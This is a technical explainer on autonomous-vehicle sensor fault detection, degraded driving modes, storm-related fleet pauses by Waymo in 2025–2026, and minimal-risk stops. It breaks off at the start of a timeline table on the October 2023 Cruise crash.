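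Every method of clearing rain from a camera lens has limits. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews several before proposing its own compressed-air design. Water-repellent sprays wear off. An ultrasonic cleaner vibrates the lens to shake droplets off, but each unit serves only one camera, needs its own power supply and control electronics, and costs more than 100 euros.

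Cleaning can also help with diagnosis. If the picture improves after a wipe, something on the lens was blocking the view. If it doesn't, the cause may be a crack, condensation inside the housing or fog outside.

The car needs an estimate of the weather to tell fog from a sensor fault. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* explains that the company's vehicles classify the conditions by whether there are raindrops on their sensor windows. They also use their sensors to measure fog, dust and rain, much as atmospheric scientists use laser instruments. Waymo combined its sensor data with readings from dedicated visibility instruments to develop a measure of visibility that the car calculates as it drives. Some test vehicles also carried instruments to measure the density of fog droplets. Waymo gives no error figures for the estimate.

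An estimate of visibility improves other checks by showing how much range a sensor should lose to fog. If visibility is 500 meters, the fog formula predicts that a lidar with a clear-air range of 120 meters will reach about 76 meters. If it reaches only 40, fog alone does not explain the loss. But the estimate comes from the same sensors that the car is checking, so dirt on a sensor's window could also make the air seem foggier than it is.

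Waymo combines measurements from its whole fleet into a map of a city's fog, so it can learn about fog on a street before the next car drives into it. Official weather stations are often at airports, and one near San Francisco stands on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the local clouds. The cars can also detect drizzle that the local weather radar misses.

### Checking one sensor against another

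The software can compare two sensors to detect faults that it couldn't find in either sensor's data alone. Suppose a lidar and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead. The software can divide the difference between the two measurements by the expected spread of that difference. The result, here called z, is the Mahalanobis distance, which the software also uses to match measurements to objects.

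With errors of 0.10 meters for the lidar and 0.30 for the radar, the expected spread of the difference between their measurements is 0.32 meters. If the lidar measures 50.0 meters and the radar 51.2, the difference is 3.8 times that spread (z = 3.8). A disagreement that large arises by chance in about one comparison in 7,000. At ten comparisons a second, that is about five times an hour with nothing wrong, so a single one is not strong evidence of a fault.

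The table shows the effect of different alarm thresholds, assuming that the errors are normally distributed and independent from one comparison to the next. In the last two columns, a fault shifts all the lidar's distances by 1 meter.

| Alarm if z exceeds | False alarms | Chance that one comparison misses the fault | Average time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 per hour | 12% | 0.1 seconds |
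| 3 | 97 per hour | 44% | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 2.3 per hour | 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | One in 48 hours | 97% | 3 seconds |

A threshold of 5 gives few false alarms, but a car at 30 meters per second would travel 90 meters before detecting the fault. A better rule is to keep the threshold at 3 and require three alarms in a row. False alarms then fall to about one every 1,400 hours, and detecting the fault takes about 1 second on average.

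Several alarms in a row are much stronger evidence of a faulty sensor than one alarm if the errors are independent from one moment to the next, but often they aren't. For example, the lidar may measure the distance to a truck's rear bumper while the radar's strongest echo comes from an axle farther forward. The two then disagree by the same amount for as long as the car follows the truck, so repeated alarms add little evidence to the first. Comparing measurements of many objects helps, because the axle's echo affects only the measurement of that truck, while a faulty lidar affects everything it measures.

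This comparison can also miss a large fault. If the lidar's distance is wrong by 5 meters, the software may fail to match the two readings and record two cars instead of detecting the error. A monitor should therefore also count objects that only one sensor detects, though fog and radar ghosts can cause these detections too.

### Finding the faulty sensor

If a lidar measures 50 meters and a radar 51, either the lidar's distance is too short or the radar's is too long. The difference is the same in both cases, so comparing them shows that a sensor is faulty but not which one.

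Wrongly guessing which sensor is at fault can make matters worse. *FlowCalib* (2026) points out that software for realigning a lidar and a camera usually corrects the lidar points. If the camera moved, the software shifts good lidar data to match the misaligned camera. The alarm then stops because the sensors agree, even though both are now wrong.

When two sensors disagree, a third can help identify the faulty one. If the lidar disagrees with both the camera and the radar, while those two agree with each other, the lidar is probably at fault. The third sensor must be precise enough, however. A camera that estimates distance to within 3 meters cannot show which of two sensors is wrong when their readings differ by 1 meter. The method also assumes that only one sensor is wrong. If something shifts the readings of two sensors in the same way, the working sensor would be identified as the faulty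 one.

### Checking against a map

A detailed map provides a reference outside the car's sensors. Suppose it records the position of every lamppost on a street to within a few centimeters. The software compares each post's lidar position with its map position and divides the difference by its expected spread, as before.

The pattern of errors in where landmarks appear helps identify the cause. If the lidar has turned 1 degree out of alignment, a post 10 meters away appears 17 centimeters out of place, and one 50 meters away appears 87 centimeters out of place. If the car's estimate of its own position is wrong instead, all the posts appear shifted by the same distance. A lidar that used to detect a certain sign from 100 meters away and now detects it only from 50 has probably lost range or is operating in fog.

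The check is partly circular because a car may work out its position by matching lidar points to the map. The matching software can then treat a lidar that has turned out of alignment as a small error in the car's heading. Roadworks and outdated maps also cause false alarms. Because the check uses fixed landmarks, it cannot show whether the car still recognizes a pedestrian.

### Checking the alignment while driving

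A lidar misaligned by 1 degree places a car 100 meters away 1.7 meters to the side of its true position, which is about half a lane. Workshops align sensors with special targets, but vibration, heat and minor collisions can shift the sensors again on the road.

In *RLCNet*, Cholakkal, Arrigoni and Braghin (2025) use a neural network to estimate, from ordinary driving data, how far a lidar, a radar and a camera have turned or moved relative to one another. The network compares the camera image with the lidar and radar points projected onto it. The researchers tested it on recordings to which they had added misalignments of up to 10 degrees and 50 centimeters, and its average error for the lidar and camera was 0.22 degrees and 0.9 centimeters. A full estimate took 54 milliseconds on a laptop.

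A single estimate of how far one sensor has rotated or shifted relative to another is noisy, so the system averages recent estimates and gives the newest the most weight. If an estimate suddenly differs from the one before, the system sets it aside until it can check it against the next one. If the average rotation or displacement exceeds its threshold, the system recalibrates. To find the sensor that moved, it compares the estimates for the three pairs of sensors. If only the lidar has moved, the estimates change for both pairs that include it but not for the camera–radar pair.

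Cholakkal and colleagues assume that the lens's optical properties have not changed and that all the clocks agree, so a lens or clock fault could be mistaken for a shifted sensor. The method also cannot detect when the rack carrying all three sensors bends and turns them together.

*FlowCalib* detects whether a lidar has turned, and around which axis, from the apparent motion of stationary objects, without a second sensor. When a car drives straight ahead, buildings and parked cars should move straight backward in the lidar data. If the lidar has turned by 1 degree, they drift sideways by 17 centimeters for every 10 meters the car travels. If the lidar has only shifted sideways, they still move straight backward on a straight road, so the shift should be much harder to detect this way.

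The network in *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) only decides whether a lidar and a camera are aligned, which takes less computing than estimating the shift between them. This result is enough to raise an alarm but not to correct the data.

### Wrong data that look right

The faults that are hardest to detect produce output that is wrong but plausible. An empty lidar point cloud is easy to recognize as a failure, but a complete one that shows every car half a lane to the left of its true position may pass every test that uses only the lidar's own data.

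Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how faults affect the driving itself. They tested 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults on Apollo, a Level 4 system from the Chinese company Baidu that mainly combines cameras and lidar. For each fault, they ran the simulated car through 100 traffic scenarios with and without the fault, and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted only scenarios in which the car drove safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and not reaching the destination.

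| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Camera: mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera: turned in its mount | 0.6 |
| Camera: wrong color balance | 9.4 |
| Camera: raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera: covered lens | 25.8 |
| Camera: broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar: noise from faulty circuits | 51.0 |
| Lidar: lost beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar: rain, snow or dirt on the cover | 85.8 |
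| Lidar: turned in its mount | 95.0 |

Apollo performed well with a turned camera but very badly with a turned lidar. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the software taking positions and distances mainly from the lidar, so the camera cannot correct them. In Apollo, turning the lidar did more harm than losing some of its beams, although it is the fault that leaves the lidar's points looking most normal.

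For each fault, a search program looked for the settings that caused the most trouble, and random settings produced fewer violations, so these figures are not crash probabilities. The results also come from one system that did not use radar as a main source, and other designs may rely less on lidar. Strong light that dazzled both sensors at once was also a serious problem.

The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real Apollo car, using cardboard boxes instead of other road users. They succeeded in about 60% of the cases with a covered lens and 82% of those with a turned lidar. The simulated faults are therefore fairly realistic, although the researchers had picked cases that had already gone wrong in simulation.

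The color fault produced data that was wrong but plausible. When the camera image had a reddish tint, Apollo mistook a green traffic light for red and stopped at the intersection. When the tint was yellowish, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. A blockage detector would have found nothing because the image was sharp and complete, and lidar and radar could not have revealed the error because they don't measure color. A second camera could reveal it if it did not have the same tint.

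Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed the sensors and altered the list of objects that the perception software passes to the driving software. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with false information. Missed vehicles, blind areas, phantom objects, delayed data and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Delayed data can be dangerous only because they are old, even if they are otherwise correct. A gradual shift in position reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. They tested only one kind of intersection, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

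### Time to detect

Even a monitor that finds every fault can be too slow to prevent a hazardous event. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time in which a fault could lead to such an event if no safeguard acts. The car has to detect the fault and respond to it within that interval. If the interval is 2 seconds and the car needs 1.5 seconds to slow down enough, the monitor has half a second to detect the fault. Of the single-comparison rules in the earlier table, a threshold of 4 would take that long on average, and a threshold of 5 would take six times as long.

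Small faults take longer to detect than large ones. Suppose a monitor estimates a sensor's misalignment ten times a second, averages the estimates, giving each one 90% of the weight of the next, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5 degrees. Ignoring noise, if the sensor suddenly turns by 1 degree, the monitor detects it after 0.7 seconds. A turn of 0.55 degrees takes 2.3 seconds, and one of 0.4 degrees never triggers the alarm, although it shifts the measured position of a car 100 meters away by 70 centimeters. Averaging over fewer estimates would make the monitor faster, but noise would then cause more false alarms.

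Some faults do no harm until another sensor fails. The car has more time to detect these, but the longer a fault stays hidden, the more likely it is that another sensor will fail in the meantime.

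## Driving on with less: lower speeds, narrower limits and paused fleets

A car that detects a blinded camera or a failed radar can sometimes keep driving in a degraded mode instead of stopping at once. Stopping in traffic has its own dangers, and the remaining sensors may be good enough for slower or simpler driving. The car can slow down, leave a larger gap to the car ahead, avoid some maneuvers or switch to a route with slower roads. It can also finish the trip and take no new passengers, or go straight back to the depot.

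The right response depends on which ability the car has lost, in which direction, and for how long. The pairings below are examples and do not come from any company's rules.

| What happens | A proportionate response |
|---|---|
| Spray covers the front camera for three seconds | Stay in lane, ease off, change lanes only after the view clears |
| Fog halves the detection range | Lower the speed, leave the freeway |
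| A sensor covering the left rear fails | Make no lane changes to the left, finish the trip, go to the depot |
| The forward radar fails in clear air | Slow down, leave a larger gap, take no new passengers |
| Part of the braking system fails | Stop as soon as it is safe |

A brief sensor loss rarely justifies ending a trip. In the spray tests by Walz and colleagues, the camera recovered within about 4 seconds. A lasting loss is more serious because another failure may follow it. If the remaining channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the figure Weast used, the chance of losing it is 1 in 30,000 during a 20-minute drive to the depot and 1 in 1,250 over an eight-hour shift. Both figures assume independent failures, so they are too low if the cause of the first failure, such as hail, is still present.

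The software also needs separate thresholds for entering and leaving degraded mode. If the detection range hovers around 50 meters in patchy fog, a car with a single threshold at 50 meters would repeatedly brake and speed up. A car can avoid this by slowing down when the range drops below 50 meters and speeding up only after the range has stayed above 60 meters for a minute.

### Speed and sight distance

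The most important limit is on speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. During a reaction time t, a car at speed v travels v·t. It then brakes at a rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a). The total must not exceed the reliable detection range d:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the highest permissible speed gives

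v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A vehicle that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 meters per second squared can travel at about 65 kilometers per hour (40 miles per hour) and still stop within a sensing range of 50 meters. If the range falls to 30 meters, the limit drops to about 49 kilometers per hour (30 miles per hour).

A wet or icy road lowers these limits because the tires grip less. The table assumes braking of 4 meters per second squared on a dry road, 2.5 on a wet one and 1 on ice. The ranges of 120, 76 and 22 meters come from the example lidar in the earlier fog calculations.

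| Reliable detection range | Dry road | Wet road | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m (clear air) | 105 km/h | 84 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 76 m (fog, 500 m visibility) | 82 km/h | 66 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 53 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 30 m | 49 km/h | 40 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 22 m (fog, 40 m visibility) | 41 km/h | 34 km/h | 22 km/h |

When sensing range shrinks, a car's safe speed falls by a smaller proportion because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the range drops to 30 meters and the car continues at 65 kilometers per hour, it will still be moving at about 46 when it hits a stationary obstacle, even after braking. Braking twice as hard would barely prevent the collision on a dry road, but a wet road may not provide enough grip.

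The range in the formula should be the distance at which the car almost always detects the hardest-to-detect object it has to stop for. A lidar that detects a truck at 120 meters may detect a pedestrian in dark clothes only at a much shorter distance. The formula also assumes a stationary obstacle. On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car needs room to stop as well. If both travel at the same speed, each has only half the range to stop in, so a range of 50 meters allows 44 kilometers per hour.

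The same arithmetic gives the minimum gap to the car ahead. If both cars travel at 20 meters per second and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least 10 meters, the distance it travels in the half second before it starts braking. Without radar, it has to infer the other car's braking from successive lidar scans. If that takes an extra half second, the minimum gap doubles to 20 meters. If its tires allow it to brake at only 2.5 meters per second squared while the car ahead brakes at 4, it needs another 30 meters.

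Waymo says its cars adjust speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction, and that they also take into account how other road users behave. The adjustment works best with some warning. Suppose the example car drives at its clear-air limit of 105 kilometers per hour into a fog bank that cuts its range to 50 meters. It travels about 80 meters, including its reaction time, before it slows to 65. Until then, it could not stop for a stationary obstacle at the edge of its range without braking harder than planned. If another car farther along the road reported the fog, the example car could slow down before reaching it.

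### The same loss on different roads

A car that stays in its lane needs to see mainly ahead. For other maneuvers it also needs a clear view in other directions, and how far it must see depends on the speed of the traffic there.

| Maneuver | Where the car must see | Distance in an example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane from 50 km/h | Ahead | 31 m |
| Turn across oncoming traffic at 50 km/h, taking 5 seconds | Ahead, in the oncoming lanes | 69 m |
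| Cross a road with traffic at 80 km/h, taking 5 seconds | Left and right | 111 m |
| Change lanes at 72 km/h in front of a car doing 108 | Behind, on the side of the new lane | 40 m, plus a safe gap |

The last row assumes that the other driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes gently, at 2 meters per second squared. A car that has lost its view to the left rear should not make that lane change on a freeway, but it can still stop in its lane. On a city street where all the traffic moves at the same speed, a much shorter view to the rear may be enough. In countries that drive on the right, losing the right-rear view may be worse than losing the left, because the car needs the right-rear view to pull over to the shoulder.

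Ye and Wang derived the detection ranges and angles needed for freeway entrances in 2022. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) extend this reasoning to a complete Level 4 car. They list the abilities the car needs in each part of its ODD, then work out which must survive each fault, given what the car has to do next. Their example car must keep 70% of its normal perception performance to drive on in degraded mode, but only 50% to make a minimal-risk stop.

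This proposal is untested. Ferreira and Fallahi applied it to a computer model of an invented car with eight sensors, and chose the performance scores themselves. The model checks whether the remaining sensors together can still do each task, then repeats the check for the front, rear, left and right.

The hypothetical car passed every overall check but failed six of the directional checks. The largest shortfall was in measuring the relative speed of traffic ahead after a radar failure in urban fog. The remaining sensors do this poorly, with assumed scores in fog that come to 0.33 for a lidar and 0.18 for a camera, compared with 0.90 for a radar.

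Ferreira and Fallahi then changed the car's rules instead of its hardware. For each of five sensor problems (camera failure, lidar failure, radar failure, misalignment and dirt), the car could either drive on or make a minimal-risk stop, which gives 32 combinations. Only four passed every check. Of those, the combination that changed the fewest rules made the car stop after any camera, lidar or radar failure.

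In the model, the response depends only on the fault, so a car that has to stop for a failed radar in fog also has to stop for it on a clear day. A real car could use finer rules. The scores are invented, so the result is not evidence about whether an actual robotaxi should stop after losing its radar. The more useful finding is that a car can pass an overall check and still have a dangerous gap in one direction.

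In the model, stopping early can also substitute for equipment. When Ferreira and Fallahi removed one sensor at a time, they found 292 additional directional failures under the original rules but only 73 if all five problems led to a stop. But their cost estimates leave out towing, interrupted trips and idle cars, so a design that saves money in the model could be expensive to run.

### Limits for a whole fleet

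An operator can also restrict many cars at once, before any of them reaches a hazard. It can exclude particular streets, exclude a type of road, or pause service in a whole city. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami while it updated its software for construction zones, but kept driving on ordinary streets in those cities. In moderate fog, an operator could likewise suspend only freeway driving, which requires a longer detection range than driving on a 40-kilometer-per-hour street.

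To set these restrictions, an operator must know what weather its cars can handle. Waymo describes four steps for approving new conditions, using snow as the example. Its engineers first study the hazard, dividing it into cases such as falling snow, slush, tire tracks and icy patches. For this step, they collected data in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. They then design sensors and software meant to work in every city. Next, they validate the system through road driving, closed-course tests in which the car loses traction on ice, and simulations of rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Finally, they expand the service, with guidelines for each area on when the cars may operate.

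The order is sensible, and simulation is probably the only practical way to prepare for snow that falls on a city once in a century. But the method's safety depends on the limits in those final guidelines. Waymo does not say at what snowfall rate, visibility or error rate it would withhold service, so outsiders cannot judge whether its limits are strict enough.

Waymo can combine its fleet's weather measurements with forecasts and official warnings to decide when to pause service. It paused its Bay Area service on December 25, 2025, because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, and later resumed it.

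### The storms of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that two lanes of Oak Street were under water, and more water was spouting from the manholes. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped in front of the spouting water and blocked one of the few lanes cars could still use. A bystander's video of it spread widely online.

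Around the same time, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay, neighborhoods a few miles apart. The car had pulled over more than ten times. Frazer could no longer reach the company's support staff and guessed that too many riders were calling at once. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists another disabled Waymo at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

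Shortly after 11, riders saw a notice in the app that Waymo had paused service because of the weather. According to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), the pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay. Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them. But the remaining cars still blocked traffic, and the full pause came at least 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street.

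The press reports describe cars held up by water on the road, not by blinded sensors. Each time Frazer's car pulled over, it probably protected him, and driving into deep water would have been worse. A flood incident in April 2026 had already led to a recall. But a response that is reasonable for one car can fail when many cars use it at once, because the stopped cars block the streets and their passengers all need help at the same time. Human drivers also had trouble, and Barmann reports that firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater at about 10:35.

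The following week, Waymo acted earlier, announcing on Sunday, November 22, that it would pause service from 4 a.m. on Monday. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air that brings heavy rain), king tides (the highest tides of the year) and public safety advisories. Waymo presented the pause as its own initiative, but San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the company had agreed to it, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). The pause had no end date, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

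### Too late or too cautious

Pausing a fleet protects its riders from a crash or a flooded car, but it also leaves them without a ride. Some will drive themselves or take a taxi through the same storm, which shifts part of the risk to other vehicles. People who cannot drive have fewer choices. Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina, quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, called a pause the responsible choice in the short term. Those pauses, in May 2026, affected five of the 11 cities Waymo served. In the longer term, riders would find it hard to rely on a taxi service that stopped in every storm.

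A pause can come too late, as on November 18. In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta only after flooding had stranded one of its cars, but in Texas it did so before the forecast storms arrived, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*.

The pause of November 23 may have started too early. Waymo withdrew its cars that Monday, but ABC News reports that Mayor Lurie advised residents to use the day for errands and holiday travel. The king tides were not due to peak until Tuesday and Wednesday. However, forecasters expected some tidal flooding from Monday onward, and Waymo had blocked traffic in a flood five days before.

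A simple model from weather forecasting explains why a good rule for pausing a fleet will often look too cautious. Let C be the cost of pausing for a day, L the loss if the fleet operates and a flood comes, and p the forecast probability of a flood. If pausing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. If the loss from a stranded fleet is 20 times the cost of a lost day of service, the operator should pause whenever the chance of flooding exceeds 5%. On days just above that threshold, about 19 out of 20 pauses will prove unnecessary. L is hard to choose because it includes harm to people who are not customers, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stopped robotaxi.

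Geographic exclusions can reduce the amount of service lost to caution. Barmann describes part of San Francisco's Mission District as notoriously prone to flooding, and the water there reportedly reached about three feet. An operator could close those blocks to its cars whenever forecasters expect heavy rain and keep serving the hills. This works less well when drains back up in unexpected places.

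The operator also needs time to withdraw its cars. When a blackout cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo paused service, told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). In a flood, the streets around parked cars may be under water before the cars can return. If withdrawing the cars takes an hour, the operator has to decide at least an hour before the flooding starts, when the forecast is less certain.

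## How the car brings itself to a minimal-risk stop

A car that has lost too much capability to keep driving, even slowly, has to perform the fallback and bring itself to a minimal-risk condition. Under SAE International's standard, this stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Waymo's 2020 safety report lists a collision as a possible reason for the stop, along with failures and departures from the operational design domain (ODD).

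The standard treats fallback and ordinary driving as separate abilities, and a system can have one without the other. During fallback the ADS may limit its own speed and steering, which engineers call limp-home mode. It may also drive outside its ODD for a while, for example when a sudden snowstorm puts the car outside its ODD before it can stop. If a severe failure leaves the ADS unable to control the car, a simpler vehicle function brakes it to a halt in its path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback.

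### How safe the stop has to be

The term "minimal risk" suggests more than its definition requires. Under SAE International's wording, the car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive back to a depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings. The January version of BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". The June version requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk.

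Bryant Walker Smith, in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objects that defining the minimal-risk condition as whatever stop a system can manage makes the definition of Level 4 circular. Every system that can reliably stop in some way would then qualify as Level 4, including one that can only brake in its own lane. Yet a car that stops in its lane when the human doesn't respond has long been the standard example of Level 3.

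Smith proposes the term "attainable condition" for the best stop the car can make with whatever still works, and "expected condition" for the stop a fully working ADS would make in the same vehicle on the same road. The expected stop is normally outside the traffic lanes. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a fully working ADS may be unable to get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets the expectation. The same holds if a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best choice available and still be a failure of the ADS.

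Smith admits the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. The distinction is still useful, because without it a manufacturer could meet the definition by fitting fewer backups.

### From the alarm to a standstill

In SAE International's example of a Level 4 fallback, a car with a system failure turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The table shows such a stop, with illustrative times, for a car traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) in the right-hand lane of a freeway when its main computer fails.

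| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The backup computer misses the main computer's heartbeats and takes control | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| It turns on the hazard lights, picks a stretch of shoulder and checks that it is clear | 3 s | 90 m |
| The car steers onto the shoulder | 5 s | 150 m |
| The car brakes gently, at 2.5 meters per second squared | 12 s | 180 m |
| Total | 20.5 s | 435 m |

The car then sets its parking brake and contacts the operator. If it instead braked firmly in its lane, at 5 meters per second squared, it would stop in 6.5 seconds and 105 meters, including the half second for detection. Pulling over therefore requires the sensors, steering, computing and power to keep working for about three times as long.

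A stored map shows where the shoulder is, but not whether a broken-down van is already on it. Some roads also have no shoulder for long stretches. A car that has slowed to 20 meters per second needs 75 seconds to cross a 1.5-kilometer bridge. If something else fails on the way, the car has to stop where it is, so the software needs a fallback stop ready throughout the maneuver.

### What has to survive the failure

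A minimal-risk stop requires brakes that still work after the first failure. Waymo's 2020 report describes the backups in its Chrysler Pacifica minivans. Two independent power sources supply the critical driving systems. The steering has two motor drives with separate controllers and power supplies, and either can steer the car. A full second braking system takes over if the first fails. Critical commands travel over two separate sets of data wiring, so the car can still pull over if a connector breaks.

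The minivans also have two inertial measurement systems, which track the car's motion from its acceleration and rotation. If every camera, lidar and radar failed, a car that had stored its position and the shape of its lane could use these systems to follow the lane briefly while braking, but it could not detect anything in its way. A heading error of half a degree would put it about 80 centimeters off course after 90 meters, roughly the margin on either side of a car in a freeway lane.

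If the car cannot steer, or has no information about where the lane goes, it can only brake in a straight line. On a bend with a radius of 800 meters, a straight stop over 90 meters leaves the car 5 meters off the lane's path, more than a lane's width.

Duplicating every part is not enough if a single fault can disable both copies. Suppose the only computer that can command the backup brakes draws its power from the same source as the main brakes. If that source fails, the main brakes stop working and the backup brakes, though intact, cannot be applied. Designers therefore have to check how each possible loss of power, wiring or computing would affect the whole chain from sensor to wheel.

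A backup can also fail unnoticed before it is needed. If a standby computer fails once every 10,000 hours and mechanics test it every 300 driving hours, there is on average a 1.5% chance that it is already broken when it is needed. Waymo's secondary computer runs continuously in the background, so the car may be able to detect a failure within seconds.

### Stopping safely and driving on

The secondary computer in the 2020 design only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop if it detects that the main computer has failed. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops safely after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps operating normally. A fail-safe backup can be smaller because it has to handle perhaps 20 seconds of simple driving, and never has to cross a busy intersection or find a passenger's front door.

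In August 2026, Waymo's *A look under our trunk* described a computing system "designed like two independent engines." The two normally work as one unit, and if either has a fault, the other takes over. Because both are in constant use, a fault in either cannot go unnoticed for long.

If one of the car's two computers fails, how much the car can still do depends on how they shared the work and how heavily each was loaded. Waymo says its computers run "full parallel workloads" but gives no figures for spare capacity. If each computer was already doing all the work, the car loses no computing ability. If they split the work evenly, the remaining computer has to do twice as much as before. It could still do everything if each had been running at 45% of capacity, because its load would rise to 90%. If each had been running at 80%, the combined work would be 160% of what one computer can do, and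 the car would have to drop three-eighths of it.

The car could stop logging data first, then process fewer frames or use smaller neural networks. Processing fewer frames slows the car's reactions, but this reduces its safe speed only slightly. On a dry road with a sensing range of 50 meters, reacting in 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5 lowers the safe speed from 65 to 61 kilometers per hour. Smaller networks may do more harm, because they could miss objects that the full ones detect.

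The bigger problem is that the car no longer has a backup computer. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but its crew diverts to a suitable airport instead of crossing the ocean. Similarly, a robotaxi running on one computer could reasonably drive to a parking lot or a nearby depot, but it should not keep taking passengers all day. Waymo does not say how far its cars may drive on one computer. Having two computers also does not protect against a software error that crashes both.

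### Where to stop

The three main choices are to stop in the lane, to stop on the shoulder or at the curb, and to drive to a chosen place such as a parking lot. Stopping in the lane is the quickest and requires little more than brakes and a view ahead, but it leaves the car in traffic. The other two choices get the car out of traffic but require more driving with damaged equipment.

A simple sum shows the trade-off. Let m be the chance of a crash during the maneuver, N the number of vehicles that come past before someone removes the car, and q the chance that any one of them hits it. The total risk is about

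R = m + Nq

Suppose the car waits half an hour for recovery. On a freeway with 1,000 vehicles an hour in each lane, 500 vehicles per lane will come by in that time. If one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a car stopped in the lane, the chance of a collision is about 5%. If one in a million hits a car on the shoulder, the chance is about 0.05%. On a city street with 400 vehicles an hour, 200 will come by, and their drivers have more time to react, so perhaps one in a million would hit a car stopped in the lane and one in 10 million would hit a car at the curb.

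The chance of a crash on the way, m, depends on what the car can still sense. With a clear view to the side, it might be 0.01%. Without one, a car in the middle lane of the freeway has to cross the right lane blind. If 1,000 vehicles an hour pass in that lane at 30 meters per second, they are on average 108 meters apart. Two cars 4.5 meters long collide if the second is within 4.5 meters ahead or behind, which covers 9 of those 108 meters, so the chance of a crash is about 8%. The table uses an assumed 1% for a blind move to the curb in the city, where cyclists may be passing. The risk of braking in the lane is assumed to be negligible.

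| | Stop in lane | Pull over with a clear side view | Pull over without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, middle lane | 5% | 0.06% | 8% |
| City street | 0.02% | 0.012% | 1% |

These inputs are invented, but they show how the best choice changes. On the freeway, pulling over with a clear view cuts the risk by a factor of about 80. In the city it cuts the risk by less than half, and the main reason to pull over is to let traffic through. Without a side view, stopping in the lane is the better choice on both roads.

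Even so, a 5% chance of a crash is terrible. Stopping in a live freeway lane is not low risk, regardless of the term used in the standard, and the crash would also be worse than in the city. A vehicle arriving at 30 meters per second carries about 14 times the energy of one arriving at 8. Designers should keep enough side and rear sensing after any single failure that the car never has to make this choice. If the car can still detect traffic ahead, continuing in its lane to a quieter road may also be safer than stopping at once.

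Whether the car can drive to a parking lot depends on how long the remaining equipment will last. With a healthy backup, the risk of another failure during a 20-minute drive there is about 1 in 30,000, much less than the risk of waiting on the freeway shoulder. If the remaining computer is overheating and lasts ten minutes on average, it has an 86% chance of failing during the same drive, compared with about 3% during the 20-second move to the shoulder and 1% during a stop in the lane.

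In Waymo's 2020 report, the car's response depends on similar factors, namely the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure. The report does not give the rules that connect these factors to the response.

### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

On October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters). She survived with severe injuries.

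The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes of the Cruise robotaxi crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two investigations into one timeline.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
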